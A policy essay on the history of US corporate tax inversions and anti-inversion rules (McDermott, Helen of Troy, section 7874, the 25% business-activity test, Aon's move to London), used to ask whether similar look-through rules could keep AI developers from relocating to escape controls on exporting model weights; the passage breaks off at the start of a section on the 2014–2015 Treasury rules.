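# Corporate tax inversions and anti-inversion rules as a model for AI relocation

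## What a corporate inversion is and why it is compared with AI firms moving abroad

A corporate inversion is a restructuring that makes a foreign company the parent of a domestic one, usually with most of the same shareholders. American companies began doing this in the early 1980s to lower their tax bills. The business itself rarely changed much. A company could keep running its plants and paying its executives in Ohio while a new parent in Bermuda, with little more than a registered address, owned the whole group. Congress and the Treasury responded with rules that disregard the foreign address when ownership or activity shows that little has moved.

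Companies that build advanced AI systems may now have a similar reason to consider changing their legal home. Governments have started to restrict what these developers may send abroad, especially the files that hold a trained model, and a developer might hope to escape its country's restrictions by becoming a foreign company. American tax officials have spent four decades writing rules that disregard such a change, with mixed results, and their experience may help show whether a similar rule could keep an AI developer under its home country's control.

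### Where a company resides

Every country that taxes companies needs a way to decide which ones are its own. The United States treats a corporation as domestic if it was created under the law of the United States, one of the states or the District of Columbia, and treats every other corporation as foreign. As the tax lawyer Scott Levine explains in *The U.S. Anti-Inversion Regime* (2022), the time a chief executive spends in Ireland does not affect this classification. The test has a handful of exceptions, and the one that matters here is section 7874, the 2004 provision against inversions.

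HMRC's *INTM120030*, a page in the British tax authority's manual, says a company is resident in the UK if it is incorporated there or if the central management and control of its business is there. The management test comes from court cases, which HMRC's *INTM120060* recounts. De Beers, the mining company, was incorporated in South Africa and did most of its trading there, but the courts held that it was resident in Britain because its board ran it from there. A 1959 case concerned the African subsidiaries of a British parent. On paper, the subsidiaries' own directors made the decisions at meetings outside Britain, but in fact they stood aside while the parent's board in Britain decided everything important. The courts based their ruling on who actually made the decisions and held that the subsidiaries were also resident in Britain.

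Canada applies the same pair of tests. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Residency of a corporation* repeats the British courts' view that a company's place of incorporation is "only a circumstance like the birth of an individual". A company that swaps its Canadian charter for a foreign one may therefore remain a Canadian resident if it keeps its central management in Canada. If it does stop being resident, it owes a 25% departure tax, subject to any treaty. Mexico, as Levine notes, disregards the place of incorporation and uses the place of management.

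Under the American test, a company's nationality was certain, but the company could change it through paperwork without relocating any staff.

### What the address was worth

Until a 2017 law cut the rate to 21%, the United States taxed corporate profits at 35%, well above the rate in most other developed countries. A corporate group with an American parent company owed that tax on its worldwide profits, while a group with a foreign parent generally owed it only on what it earned in the United States.

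Two provisions eased the worldwide tax. A company could subtract the foreign tax it had already paid from its American tax, and it could put off the American tax on most foreign business profits until it brought the money home, which was known as deferral. Suppose an American company's Irish subsidiary earned $100 and paid Irish tax at 12.5%. If the subsidiary sent the profit home as a dividend, the American tax was $35 less the $12.50 already paid, or $22.50. If the money stayed in Ireland, the company could put off paying the $22.50, possibly for many years. Neely and Sherrer (2017), in *A Look at Corporate Inversions, Inside and Out*, cite estimates that companies left as much as $2.5 trillion abroad on these terms.

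Executives defended inversions as a way to compete with foreign rivals that paid less tax. The law professor Edward Kleinbard disagreed in a 2014 article that Levine cites, arguing that American multinationals had become so good at moving foreign income into low-tax countries that they were at no competitive disadvantage. Both arguments concerned the high American tax rate on worldwide income, which a company could escape by moving under a foreign parent company. Herzfeld (2026), in *Inverting the Tax Landscape*, traces the inversion trend largely to this mismatch between the American system and those of most other countries, and writes that the world has since "flipped on its head".

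### A simple inversion, step by step

The Congressional Research Service's *Firms That Incorporate Abroad for Tax Purposes* (2010) describes a common form of the transaction. For an imaginary manufacturer, Acme, with a Delaware charter, offices in Ohio and thousands of shareholders, it would go like this:

1. Acme's lawyers set up a new company in Bermuda, which has no corporate income tax.
2. The Bermuda company sets up an American subsidiary of its own, an empty shell.
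3. Acme merges with the shell. Under the terms of the merger, every Acme share turns into a share of the Bermuda company.
4. Acme's old shareholders now own the Bermuda company, and the Bermuda company owns Acme.

Pamela Olson, speaking for the Treasury, told a Senate subcommittee in 2002 that all forms of corporate inversion involved "little or no immediate operational change" (*Testimony of Pamela Olson, Assistant Secretary (Tax Policy)*).

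Acme was still an American corporation, so the United States continued to tax its worldwide income, including what its foreign subsidiaries sent home. To get the full benefit of the inversion, the group had to transfer those subsidiaries from Acme to the Bermuda parent, or at least put new foreign business directly under the parent. Inverted groups often did this.

In an inversion, transferring existing subsidiaries could itself trigger tax, and shareholders owed capital gains tax on the share swap as if they had sold their stock, although they received no cash. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this shareholder tax discouraged inversions, and that it became less of a deterrent when share prices fell in the early 2000s, because shareholders with smaller gains owed less tax. Many shareholders were exempt anyway. Stanley Works, a toolmaker that announced an inversion and then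 dropped it, pointed out that only 40% of its shares were in taxable accounts.

Inversions into empty Bermuda companies largely disappeared after 2004. Later inversions usually involved a merger with a real foreign business, but the American company's shareholders still ended up owning most of the combined company.

### Untaxed foreign profit and earnings stripping

Inversions saved tax in two main ways. First, the group's future foreign profits permanently fell outside the American tax once a foreign parent earned them through its own subsidiaries. In the Irish example, the group would never owe the $22.50 that deferral had postponed on any new profits.

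The other was earnings stripping, which means moving taxable profit out of a US subsidiary, mainly through interest on loans from its foreign parent. Suppose Acme earns $100 in the United States and owes $35 in tax. Its new parent lends it money, and Acme pays $40 a year in interest. Interest is deductible, so Acme's taxable profit drops to $60 and its tax to $21. The parent receives the $40 in Bermuda, which doesn't tax it. The group has saved $14 without owing any more to outside lenders.

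An American parent could not easily get the same tax saving by borrowing from its own foreign subsidiary, because the United States taxed that kind of interest income immediately. Even with a foreign parent, interest that an American company paid to a related foreign lender was subject to a 30% withholding tax, which would take back $12 of the $14 saved in the example. Many tax treaties reduced or eliminated this tax, so lending from a treaty country saved money. A 1989 law also denied some interest deductions, but only to heavily indebted companies whose net interest exceeded half of their adjusted income, so Acme could still deduct its $40.

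The Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of Corporate Inversions* (2017) found that companies' worldwide tax fell from an average of 29% of earnings in the year before inversion to 18% in the year after. It covered companies that inverted between 1994 and 2014 and reported a profit in both years. Their US tax expense fell by about $65 million on average while their other corporate taxes rose by about $20 million, as one would expect if profit was moving from the United States to countries that taxed it more lightly. Results varied widely, and some companies paid a higher share of earnings in tax afterwards. The office also cites a 2004 study by Jim Seida and William Wempe, who found that much of the benefit from the inversions of 2002 seemed to come from debt. If that is right, a good part of the benefit was lower tax on *American* profits, which is hard to reconcile with the argument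 about competing abroad.

### Model weights and the wish to leave

Other laws besides tax also depend on a company's nationality. Levine mentions cannabis businesses that inverted into Canada because federal law made it hard to list their shares in the United States. Rosenblum warns more generally in *The Futility of Walls* that as companies gain the power to choose the laws that govern them, states lose some of their ability to tax and regulate.

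For AI developers, the laws in question concern model weights. Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model does its tasks well. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes weights as the parameters "that encode an AI model's intelligence". Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, but the result is a set of files, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable computers without repeating the training. The files can be copied over a network like any other data, leaving the original in place.

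A weight control is a national rule that bans the transfer of certain model weights abroad or to foreign persons, or requires a licence for it. For example, the American rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. Such controls are usually meant to stop hostile governments or criminal groups from using powerful models for cyberattacks or other harm.

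Export controls can cause a developer to lose foreign customers and create trouble with its own staff. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, written after a US order barred foreign nationals from two American models, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American labs at up to 70%. A ban on foreign nationals can lock many of those engineers out of the models they build. A developer might also want to leave for political reasons. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists democratic backsliding, government pressure on particular companies and restrictive regulation among the possible motives. Developers in other countries can have similar motives. According to KrASIA's *Has China become too risky a home for AI startups*, the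 AI developer Manus reportedly moved from China to Singapore mainly to reduce its exposure to Chinese regulation and geopolitical risk.

A Redwood Research essay argues that a company would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property to become independent of the US government, and that the president could use existing export and emergency powers to stop it. This seems persuasive for a full departure. But the essay does not discuss inversions, in which a company moves its legal address abroad and leaves almost everything else in the US.

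How far an AI firm could escape a government control by moving its legal home abroad depends on how the control is written. A ban on exporting model weights applies to anyone who holds the files inside the country, so a new parent company in Bermuda would not by itself let the firm export them. The move matters more if a rule applies to companies because of their nationality, or if the group plans to train its next model in another country.

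### Moves on paper, real moves and look-through rules

"Relocation" can therefore mean changing a company's legal home or moving its managers, staff, computers or model weights to another country. A change of legal home happens on paper, while the others are real moves that need not happen together or in any fixed order. Digital Watch's *AI development by Chinese companies shifts abroad* reports that some Chinese companies have trained models on servers leased outside China, which softens the effect of American chip restrictions. This is the reverse of an inversion, in which a company moves its legal home abroad but leaves its operations where they are.

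A government that sees companies leaving can tolerate it or extend its rules across the border. *AI regulation*, an article on competition between jurisdictions, treats this choice as the third move in a game between regulator and company. One way to extend the rules is a look-through rule, which determines a company's nationality by its owners, activity or managers instead of its place of incorporation or stated headquarters.

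A test of *owners* compares the shareholders before and after the move. Section 7874 works mainly in this way, and it is easy to apply in the Acme example because the same people own the group as before. The test is less effective when foreigners buy a company outright. It does not reach a start-up whose founders incorporate abroad from the beginning, because there is no earlier American company to compare it with. Olson pointed out this route to the senators in 2002.

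Under a test of *activity*, officials count the employees, payroll, assets and income a company has in the country it claims as home. Section 7874 includes such a test as an exception, and since 2012 a group has needed about a quarter of its business in the new parent's country to qualify. The test is awkward to apply to an AI developer because the company may have a few thousand staff in one country and rent most of its computing power in another, and its most valuable asset is a set of files.

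Britain and Canada use a test based on where a company's managers work. Marples and Gravelle (2021) report in *Corporate Expatriation, Inversions, and Mergers* that the Biden administration proposed adding a version of this test to American law. It can cover a start-up founded abroad that an ownership test would miss, if the start-up's leaders work in the country making the rule. But officials have to find out who really makes the decisions, and a few executives can move more easily than a factory or a data centre.

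All three tests work best against a company that changes its legal home without moving its operations. A company that has moved enough of its staff and business abroad will pass an activity test, and the American exception is meant to let such companies leave. That may be tolerable when the government only wants tax, since it can still tax the profit the company earns inside the country. But when the government wants to control model weights, the developer it most needs to stop is the one that leaves with its engineers, its computers and a copy of the weights.

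## From McDermott to the 2004 law that disregards a foreign address

### McDermott moves to Panama

McDermott, an oil and gas conglomerate, became the first American company to invert when it moved its legal home to Panama in 1982. According to Levine, McDermott's existing Panamanian subsidiary created a new American company and merged it into McDermott. In the merger, McDermott's shareholders swapped their shares for shares of the Panamanian subsidiary, which became McDermott's parent.

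Most of the benefit came from profit that McDermott had already earned. Its foreign subsidiaries held large sums on which the company had deferred American tax. After the swap, McDermott could take those subsidiaries out of American control, as tax law defines it, and use the money without sending it through an American company.

Congress responded in 1984 with a provision written closely around what McDermott had done. It applies when the shareholders of an American parent swap their stock for stock of the parent's own foreign subsidiary. The American parent must count the subsidiary's untaxed profit as a dividend and pay tax on it at once, which defeats the purpose of the deal. But the provision doesn't affect a company that puts a newly created foreign parent on top, because a new company has no past profits to tax.

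Levine writes that no other significant American company tried to invert for nearly a dozen years, and thinks Congress's approach may have worked for a while. But we can't know how many companies would have tried without the 1984 law.

### Helen of Troy and the tax on shareholders

In 1993 Helen of Troy, a publicly traded cosmetics company, reorganised under a Bermuda parent. This time the Treasury responded, by taxing the shareholders.

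People who swap their stock in a corporate merger usually owe no tax until they sell the new shares. Under rules the Treasury announced in 1994, American shareholders owed capital gains tax immediately if they received more than half of the foreign company, by votes or by value. To defer the tax, they also needed the foreign company to have an active business abroad and to be worth at least as much as the American company. An empty Bermuda company could not meet any of these conditions.

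The rules did not stop the next wave of inversions, and Levine considers them largely ineffective. The tax fell on the shareholders, while the company kept the savings from the inversion year after year. Boards seemed to care more about the group's tax rate than about a single tax bill for their shareholders.

Shareholders' tax bills were also shrinking. The top federal rate on capital gains fell from 28% to 20% in 1997 and to 15% in 2003, and the stock market fell sharply after March 2000. Suppose an investor bought a share at $40. If it was worth $100 when the company inverted and the rate was 28%, she owed $16.80. If it was worth $50 and the rate was 20%, she owed $2. Fewer shareholders were taxable, too. Levine cites an estimate that taxable accounts held 83.6% of American corporate stock in 1965 and 24.2% in 2015.

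Even the shareholders who did owe the tax may not always have paid it. Brokers had to tell the tax authorities about stock sold for cash, but nobody had to report an exchange of one company's stock for another's. The U.S. Treasury Department issued reporting rules in November 2002, partly to remind shareholders that they had to declare these gains.

### The Bermuda wave

Tyco, a conglomerate, became a Bermuda company in 1997 by merging with ADT, a security business that was already incorporated there. Ingersoll-Rand, an industrial manufacturer, asked its shareholders in late 2001 to approve a move to Bermuda without a merger partner. Stanley Works, a Connecticut toolmaker, announced a similar plan in February 2002 and abandoned it that August, while Congress was working on bills to stop such moves.

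Olson told the Senate that the companies, in documents prepared for shareholder votes, gave "substantial reductions in overall corporate taxes" as a key reason for inverting. The Congressional Research Service (2003) thought the main near-term effect of these inversions was probably lost tax revenue. Unless the government cut spending or borrowed more, other taxpayers would have to make up the difference.

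A few months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, members of both parties were calling inversions disloyal. Representative Richard Neal of Massachusetts spoke of "corporate traitors". Some members disagreed, including Kevin Brady of Texas, who said that companies in Houston had incorporated abroad to compete and that this had saved manufacturing and research jobs in the area.

Bill Thomas, chairman of the tax-writing House Committee on Ways and Means, blamed the tax code for driving companies to "move their mailboxes". At a June 2002 hearing, recorded in the committee's *Corporate Inversions* (2002), he recalled that California had once taxed inventories, and that Sears and other large companies had responded by building warehouses in Nevada. California repealed the tax and expected the companies to return, but they had already paid for the warehouses and stayed in Nevada. His example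 involved a real move, whereas an inverted company had usually built nothing in Bermuda that would keep it there.

### The Treasury's 2002 study

The U.S. Treasury Department published a preliminary study of inversions on May 17, 2002. Paul O'Neill, the Treasury secretary, said the government needed to fix a tax code that let companies cut the tax on their American business by "nominally moving their headquarters offshore".

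Olson presented the findings to the House committee and raised three concerns. An inverted group eroded the American tax base when it moved income from its American companies to its foreign ones. It also gained an advantage over competitors that still had an American parent. And the public lost confidence that the tax system was fair when companies could lower their taxes this way.

All three concerns were about tax on profits earned inside the United States, and the Treasury designed its remedy accordingly. Olson called the interest deductions used in earnings stripping the "juice" in an inversion. Bermuda had no treaty that would exempt the interest from the 30% withholding tax, but many of the new parent companies could qualify as residents of a country that did.

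The Treasury wanted to limit the deductions by comparing the debt of a group's American companies with that of the whole group. Suppose Acme, the imaginary Ohio manufacturer, owes its Bermuda parent 50 cents for every dollar of Acme's assets, while the group as a whole owes outside lenders 30 cents per dollar. Acme could no longer deduct the interest on the extra 20 cents, which is two-fifths of its debt. If it paid its parent $40 in interest, it would lose $16 of deductions.

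The proposal covered every foreign-owned group in the United States, including those that had never been American. Olson argued that a rule aimed only at inversions would leave American companies exposed to foreign takeovers, since a foreign buyer could still use the deductions and so could pay more. Jobs and orders for suppliers might then follow the new owners abroad. But a broad rule would also raise taxes on foreign investors who had never avoided tax. The Congressional Research Service (2002) also noted that the study's near-term proposals protected the domestic tax base but not the tax revenue from foreign income. The Treasury thought the American tax on foreign income was part of the problem and wanted a longer review of it.

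Many in Congress preferred to act against the inversions themselves. Levine lists eight bills from 2002 alone, with titles such as the Uncle Sam Wants You Act and the No Tax Breaks for Corporations Renouncing America Act. In November 2002 Congress barred the new Department of Homeland Security from giving contracts to inverted companies, but let the ban be waived on broad grounds. The tax section of the New York State Bar Association agreed that action was urgent, but thought it would be "extremely unfortunate" if Congress did nothing else. Andrew Berg, an officer of the section, wrote to the government to propose that any new law expire after three years, so that Congress would have to return to the larger question.

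### The bargain of 2004

The House and the Senate both wanted to measure how much of the new foreign company the old shareholders owned, but they proposed different thresholds and penalties. The House bill covered companies whose old shareholders kept at least 60%, and would have made them pay full tax when they transferred assets out of the American group. The stricter Senate proposal would have treated the foreign parent as an American company if the old shareholders kept 80% or more, and applied the milder House penalties if they kept more than 50% but less than 80%.

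The two chambers settled on the Senate's rule at 80% and the House's rule from 60%. They also dropped a Senate proposal for tighter limits on inverted companies' interest deductions, so the final law did nothing about the deductions that the Treasury had identified as the main attraction of inverting. The House committee described inversions as "a symptom of larger problems", and Levine reads its report as an admission that the new provision was a stopgap. But Congress gave the provision no expiry date, and it is still in force.

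### Section 7874, step by step

President Bush signed the law in October 2004. Section 7874 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Rules relating to expatriated entities and their foreign parents*, applies when a deal meets three conditions.

1. A foreign company acquires substantially all of the property of an American company. Buying the American company's stock counts, and so does a series of smaller steps under a single plan.
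2. After the acquisition, the American company's former shareholders hold at least 60% of the foreign company because they held stock in the American one. This share is the ownership fraction. The test looks at both votes and value, and reaching 60% on either is enough, so a company cannot avoid it by giving its old shareholders stock with weak voting rights.
3. The group does not have substantial business activities in the foreign company's home country, compared with its business worldwide.

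Congress expected companies to manipulate the ownership fraction. The simplest way was to have the new Bermuda parent sell stock to outside investors as part of the deal. If Acme's old shareholders received 100 shares and new investors bought 50, the old shareholders would hold only 67% of the company. Section 7874 excludes stock sold in a related public offering, which brings the fraction back to 100%. The law also disregards transfers of property or debts if one of their main purposes is to avoid the section. And it gives the Treasury an unusual power to write regulations that "treat stock as not stock", which became important ten years later.

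If the ownership fraction is 80% or more, the United States treats the foreign parent as an American company for all tax purposes, so the parent owes American tax on its worldwide income. It cannot use a tax treaty to avoid this, because Congress wrote the section to override treaties. The company may end up worse off than before the inversion. Levine gives the example of a Canadian parent, which would owe both Canadian and American tax on its worldwide income.

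From 60% up to 80%, the United States accepts that the parent is foreign but taxes the American company's "inversion gain" in full for the next ten years. This is mainly the profit the company makes when it transfers subsidiaries or other property out of the American group as part of the inversion, or later sells or licenses property to related foreign companies. Suppose Acme had $100 million of losses from earlier years and sold a foreign subsidiary to its new parent at a gain of $100 million. Normally the losses would have canceled the gain and Acme would have owed nothing. Under section 7874, it would have owed $35 million at the tax rate of the time.

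The restriction makes it expensive to move existing businesses and patents out of the American group. It does not apply to new foreign business that the parent sets up itself, or to interest that the American company pays to its parent. A group with an ownership fraction of 75% could therefore keep both main benefits of inverting if it left its existing foreign subsidiaries where they were or paid the tax on moving them.

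In the same law, Congress put a 15% excise tax on the stock-based pay of a company's insiders, chiefly its directors and senior executives. The tax covers stock and options they hold at any time in the twelve months starting six months before the acquisition. An executive with $20 million of such pay would owe $3 million. The shareholder tax of the 1990s had little influence on the people who decided whether to invert, while the excise tax applies to them personally. It applies only in the band from 60% to 80%, presumably because a company at 80% or more gains nothing from the inversion.

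Section 7874 covers acquisitions completed after March 4, 2003, about nineteen months before it became law. The retroactive date removes the reward for rushing to finish a deal while Congress debates. Earlier inversions were exempt, so Tyco and Ingersoll-Rand kept their foreign status, and competitors that had waited could no longer copy them.

### How large a foreign partner must be

Under section 7874's ownership test, the result of a merger depends on the size of the foreign company relative to the American one. Suppose the American company is worth 100 and the foreign company is worth *F*. They combine under a new foreign parent, and both sets of shareholders receive stock in proportion to the value of their company. The American company's former shareholders then own 100 / (100 + *F*) of the new parent.

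This falls below 80% only if 100 + *F* is more than 125, so the foreign company must be worth more than 25. It falls below 60% only if the foreign company is worth more than about 67.

| Value of the foreign company | Ownership fraction | Treatment under section 7874 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (an empty Bermuda company) | 100% | The parent is American for all tax purposes |
| 25 | 80% | The parent is American for all tax purposes |
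| 30 | 77% | The parent is foreign, with ten years of restrictions |
| 60 | 62.5% | The parent is foreign, with ten years of restrictions |
| 70 | 59% | The parent is foreign, with no restrictions |

The Senate's version would have applied the restrictions unless the foreign company was at least as large as the American one. The compromise with the House started them at 60%, which freed any company that could find a foreign partner about two-thirds its own size. The shareholder tax of the 1990s still started at 50%, so American shareholders in such a merger could owe tax on their gains even when section 7874 did not apply to the company.

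The calculation is easy when everyone agrees on what counts as the acquisition and who the former owners are, but sometimes they don't. In June 2014 the Internal Revenue Service sent a notice to Delphi Automotive, a car-parts maker whose parent company was incorporated in Jersey and resident in Britain for tax. The agency claimed that the 80% rule applied to Delphi because of a 2009 transaction, so it had been an American company for almost five years. Delphi appealed, and in April 2016 it announced that the agency's appeals office had found no adjustment necessary for 2009 and 2010.

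### The end of the empty Bermuda parent

A company that only changes its address has an ownership fraction of 100%, and it cannot use the exception for business activity unless it has a real business in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands. After 2004, such a company would have remained American for tax purposes, even after paying its lawyers and perhaps leaving its shareholders with a capital gains bill. Marples and Gravelle conclude that the law effectively ended moves to tax havens where companies did no real business.

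Inversions of all kinds became rare for a while, and the Congressional Budget Office counted ten between 2004 and 2011. Levine is cautious about how much of the decline to credit to section 7874, since companies could still defer the tax on their foreign profits and some were waiting for Congress to reform the whole system. His caution seems right for the total, but the disappearance of inversions to shell companies in places like Bermuda is better evidence of the law's effect. Companies had the same tax reasons to want a Bermuda parent in 2005 as in 2001, but a shell company there no longer saved them any tax.

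Marples and Gravelle point out that companies that wanted to leave still had two routes. One was to merge with a foreign company large enough to bring the ownership fraction below 80%. Such a merger takes much more work than registering a company in Bermuda, because the American company has to find a suitable business and agree on a price. But it also gives the company a commercial reason for the deal, so the government has more trouble arguing that the move is only about tax.

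The other route was the exception for business activity. A company with large operations in Britain, for example, could put a new parent there and keep all of its old shareholders. Congress left the Treasury to decide how much business in the new country would be "substantial".

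## Moves to Britain and the test of real business activity, 2009–2012

### Why Congress made an exception

In its report on the bill, the Senate Finance Committee objected to inversions that left a company with a "minimal presence" in the country where it was incorporated. In *Guidance Under Section 7874 Regarding Expatriated Entities and Their Foreign Parents* (2006), the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) took this to mean that Congress was concerned about inversions into countries where the group had no meaningful business. The exception in section 7874 therefore covers only groups with "substantial business activities" in the new parent's country, compared with their business worldwide.

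Leaving "substantial" undefined had some advantages. Any single figure would suit some industries better than others, and changing a figure set in the statute would have required another act of Congress. The Treasury could revise its own definition by regulation, and it issued three versions between 2006 and 2012.

### From a 10% safe harbour to a case-by-case test

The 2006 version gave companies two ways to qualify for the exemption. A safe harbour guaranteed it to any group with at least 10% of its employees (by headcount and by pay), 10% of its tangible property and 10% of its sales in the new country. A group that fell short could still argue that it qualified based on all the facts, such as how long it had operated in the country, whether it had managers there and how important the local business was to the whole group.

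The IRS excluded intangible property from the safe harbour because its use, value and location were often hard to establish. That exclusion would also apply to an AI developer's model weights. The agency considered a threshold above 10% but decided, after reading outside comments, that 10% was reasonable.

At that level, a company with 10% of its business in Britain and most of the rest in the United States could become British without moving anything. The Treasury withdrew the safe harbour in June 2009 because, according to the Federal Register (2009), it had concluded that the 10% standard might protect companies that were merely changing their place of incorporation. Only the case-by-case test remained, without its earlier worked examples, and the IRS would not ordinarily tell a company in advance whether it passed. The Tax Adviser, a professional magazine, complained in 2010 of "unwelcome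 uncertainty".

Wrongly assuming that a company passed the test could be very expensive, because if the company had kept all its old shareholders, its new parent would be taxed as American. Needham (2012) wrote for the tax section of the New York State Bar Association, in *NYSBA Tax Section Suggests Changes to Substantial Business Activities Test*, that companies would hesitate to rely on a case-by-case test except in obvious cases, but a few companies did take the risk.

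### Tim Hortons, the oil drillers and Aon

Tim Hortons, a restaurant chain founded in Canada, became American when Wendy's bought it in 1995. Wendy's spun it off in 2006, and in 2009 Tim Hortons used the business activity exception to return to Canada. Even a strict reading of the exception seems to allow for a company returning to the country where it began.

The moves to Britain are harder to judge. Marples and Gravelle, citing an article by Bret Wells, name Ensco, Rowan and Aon as companies that used the exception to move there. They describe tax savings as the only apparent objective. Ensco and Rowan drilled for oil, and Marples and Gravelle suggest that work in the North Sea may have helped them qualify.

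Once Ensco was based in Britain, other companies could get a British parent by merging with it. In 2011 it merged with Pride, an American company, and the combined group kept its headquarters in Britain. Pride's directors recommended the merger to their shareholders partly because Ensco was based in a country with "a favorable tax regime and an extensive network of tax treaties".

Aon, an insurance broker and consulting firm based in Chicago, announced in January 2012 that it would move its headquarters to London. Aon (2012) said it was moving to be closer to the London insurance market and to have access to emerging markets, and promised that the move would not eliminate any American jobs. The company had more than 61,000 staff worldwide, about 6,000 of them in the Chicago area. *Aon moves global headquarters from Chicago to London* (2012) reported that only about 20 people would relocate,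 including the chief executive and about half of the leadership team. The same article reported that Aon's tax rate could fall from 30% to 26%, which would save $40 million a year on every $1 billion of profit.

Aon's *Proxy Statement* (2012), sent to shareholders before their vote, described a plan to exchange each share of the Delaware company for one share of a new English company, with the business carrying on as before. It listed a lower global tax rate among the expected benefits, described Aon's existing operations in Britain as substantial, and warned that the IRS would not rule on whether the anti-inversion rules applied. Aon completed the move on April 2, 2012, and its American shareholders owed tax on any gain up to that morning's price of $49.08 a share, as Aon's *Electronic Proxy Voting* explains.

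Aon did more than the companies that had moved to Bermuda, since it already had a large business in London and sent some of its top managers there. Moving those managers might have mattered a good deal under a management-and-control test, but very few of Aon's staff moved.

### Why Britain

A company using the exception needed a country with a real economy where it already operated, preferably one with low taxes. Britain became a better fit in 2009, when it adopted a territorial tax system, under which a country largely does not tax its companies' foreign business profits. A British parent would generally not have owed the $22.50 in tax that the American parent owed on its Irish profit in the earlier example.

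Britain was also lowering its corporate tax rate, which reached 20% in 2015, while the American rate stayed at 35%. In a 2006 case brought by the food company Cadbury Schweppes, the European Court of Justice had limited Britain's power to tax parent companies on profits that their subsidiaries kept in low-tax countries. Before its move, Aon obtained a ruling from the British tax authority that, subject to conditions, exempted it from the rules on foreign subsidiaries until two years after the end of the accounting period in which the merger took place.

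Marples and Gravelle add that European Union rules on freedom of movement prevented Britain from passing an anti-inversion law. They suggest that this may have influenced Britain's decision to cut taxes. If so, Britain was trying to keep its own companies from leaving, and American companies benefited from the same tax cuts.

### The 25% line

In June 2012, two months after Aon's move, the Treasury replaced the case-by-case test with a fixed threshold. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2012), a group has substantial business activities in the new parent's country only if that country accounts for at least 25% of the group's headcount, employee pay, assets and income, each measured separately.

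| Measure | What counts toward the country's share | When the group measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Employees who worked there for more time than in any other single country | On the test date |
| Pay | Wages, benefits, deferred pay and payroll taxes for those employees | Over the year ending on the test date |
| Assets | Land, buildings and equipment used in an active business there | On the test date |
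| Income | Gross income from ordinary sales to unrelated customers located there | Over the year ending on the test date |

The company may choose either the day the acquisition closes or the last day of the month before as the test date, but it must use the same date for every measure. A piece of equipment generally counts only if it is in the country when the deal closes and spent more of the preceding year there than anywhere else. Rented property counts at eight times its annual rent, so an office rented for $1 million a year adds $8 million to the group's assets.

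The 2012 rule applied to acquisitions completed on or after June 7 of that year. Under the IRS's *Substantial Business Activities* (2012), companies that had signed a binding agreement or described the deal in a securities filing by that day could still choose the old test.

A company might try to reach 25% by moving staff or equipment just before the deal. Suppose Acme, the imaginary Ohio manufacturer, has 22% of its employees in Britain and transfers another 5% there mainly to pass the test. The transferred employees count in Acme's worldwide total but not toward the British share, which stays at 22%. The same applies to employees in Britain whom Acme already plans to send elsewhere after the deal.

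### A group that passes three measures and fails the fourth

Suppose instead that Acme has a large, long-established business in Britain that makes machinery mostly for customers in France and Germany. Acme wants to put a British parent company on top of the group and keep all its shareholders.

- Acme has 10,000 employees, of whom 4,000 are based in Britain, so its British share is 40%.
- It spends $800 million a year on pay, including $280 million for the British employees, or 35%.
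- It owns plants and equipment worth $1,840 million and pays $20 million a year in rent, which counts as another $160 million, for a total of $2,000 million. In Britain it owns $520 million of property and pays $10 million in rent, which counts as $80 million. The British total is $600 million, or 30%.
- Its gross income is $1,000 million, but only $150 million comes from customers in Britain, or 15%.

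Acme fails the test because it scores 15% on the last measure. Its high scores on the other measures cannot make up for this, and it cannot ask the IRS to consider how long it has been in Britain. With an ownership fraction of 100%, its new British parent would be treated as an American company for tax purposes.

Needham showed that a manufacturer with all its employees and factories in one country would fail the test there if it exported more than 75% of its output. A company that did all its research in one country and licensed the results mostly to customers abroad would also fail. The bar association's tax section called the 25% figure a reasonable measure. But it asked the Treasury to require 25% on only two of the three tests (employees, assets and income), as long as the average of all three also reached 25%, a change that would have let Acme pass.

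The Treasury rejected this in its final rule, the IRS's *Substantial Business Activities* (2015), and kept the threshold for every measure. It also refused to count independent contractors, although they do much of the work in industries such as oil drilling, and gave no special treatment to servers that a company uses but does not own. But it relaxed the rule for ships, aircraft and vehicles used in transport, which no longer had to be in the country on the day the deal closed.

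### What the line achieved

The fixed threshold removed most of the uncertainty. A company could work out its four percentages before asking its shareholders to vote, and the IRS reported in 2015 that the rule had been easier to administer than the case-by-case test. Some doubt remained because the rule against moving staff or equipment to pass the test depends on the company's purpose. Needham had asked the Treasury to drop that rule for this reason, but the Treasury kept it because a company could otherwise shift enough people or property to reach 25%.

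The threshold also made the exception very hard to use. Some commenters thought it unlikely that a global group would have a quarter of its business in any one country. If more than half of a group's business is in the United States, at most one foreign country can hold a quarter of it, and the group must reach a quarter there on all four measures. Aon had 61,000 employees, so it would have needed about 6,100 in Britain to meet the headcount part of the old safe harbour and about 15,250 to meet the headcount part of the new test.

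Marples and Gravelle conclude that the 2012 rule effectively closed this route. That seems right for most large companies, but only a handful had used the exception before, so the rule may have prevented few moves. The rule was also stricter than it needed to be to address the Senate committee's complaint about a "minimal presence". Acme, for example, has 4,000 employees in Britain, which is far more than a minimal presence.

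The test is also an odd way to judge whether a company has really moved. A group with 26% of its business in Britain and 70% in the United States can pass without relocating anyone. If a group with 20% in Britain moves more people there in order to qualify, those people do not count. This makes the rule hard to manipulate, but it favors companies that already had a large business in Britain over those that move there.

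American companies could still move abroad by merging with a foreign company. In May 2012, a few weeks before the Treasury issued its new rule, the American manufacturer Eaton announced a merger with Cooper, an Irish-incorporated company that had moved its incorporation out of the United States before the 2004 law. Eaton's shareholders were expected to own 73% of the combined company, and Eaton forecast $165 million in tax benefits for 2016.

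## Burger King, AbbVie and the Treasury rules of 2014 and 2015

### Merging with a smaller foreign company

Eaton's merger with Cooper shows how the second wave of inversions worked. Both companies became subsidiaries of a new parent incorporated in Ireland, which, like Britain, had a territorial tax system. Eaton's chairman ran the combined group. Eaton's shareholders held 73% of the new parent, a stake low enough for the United States to accept it as foreign.

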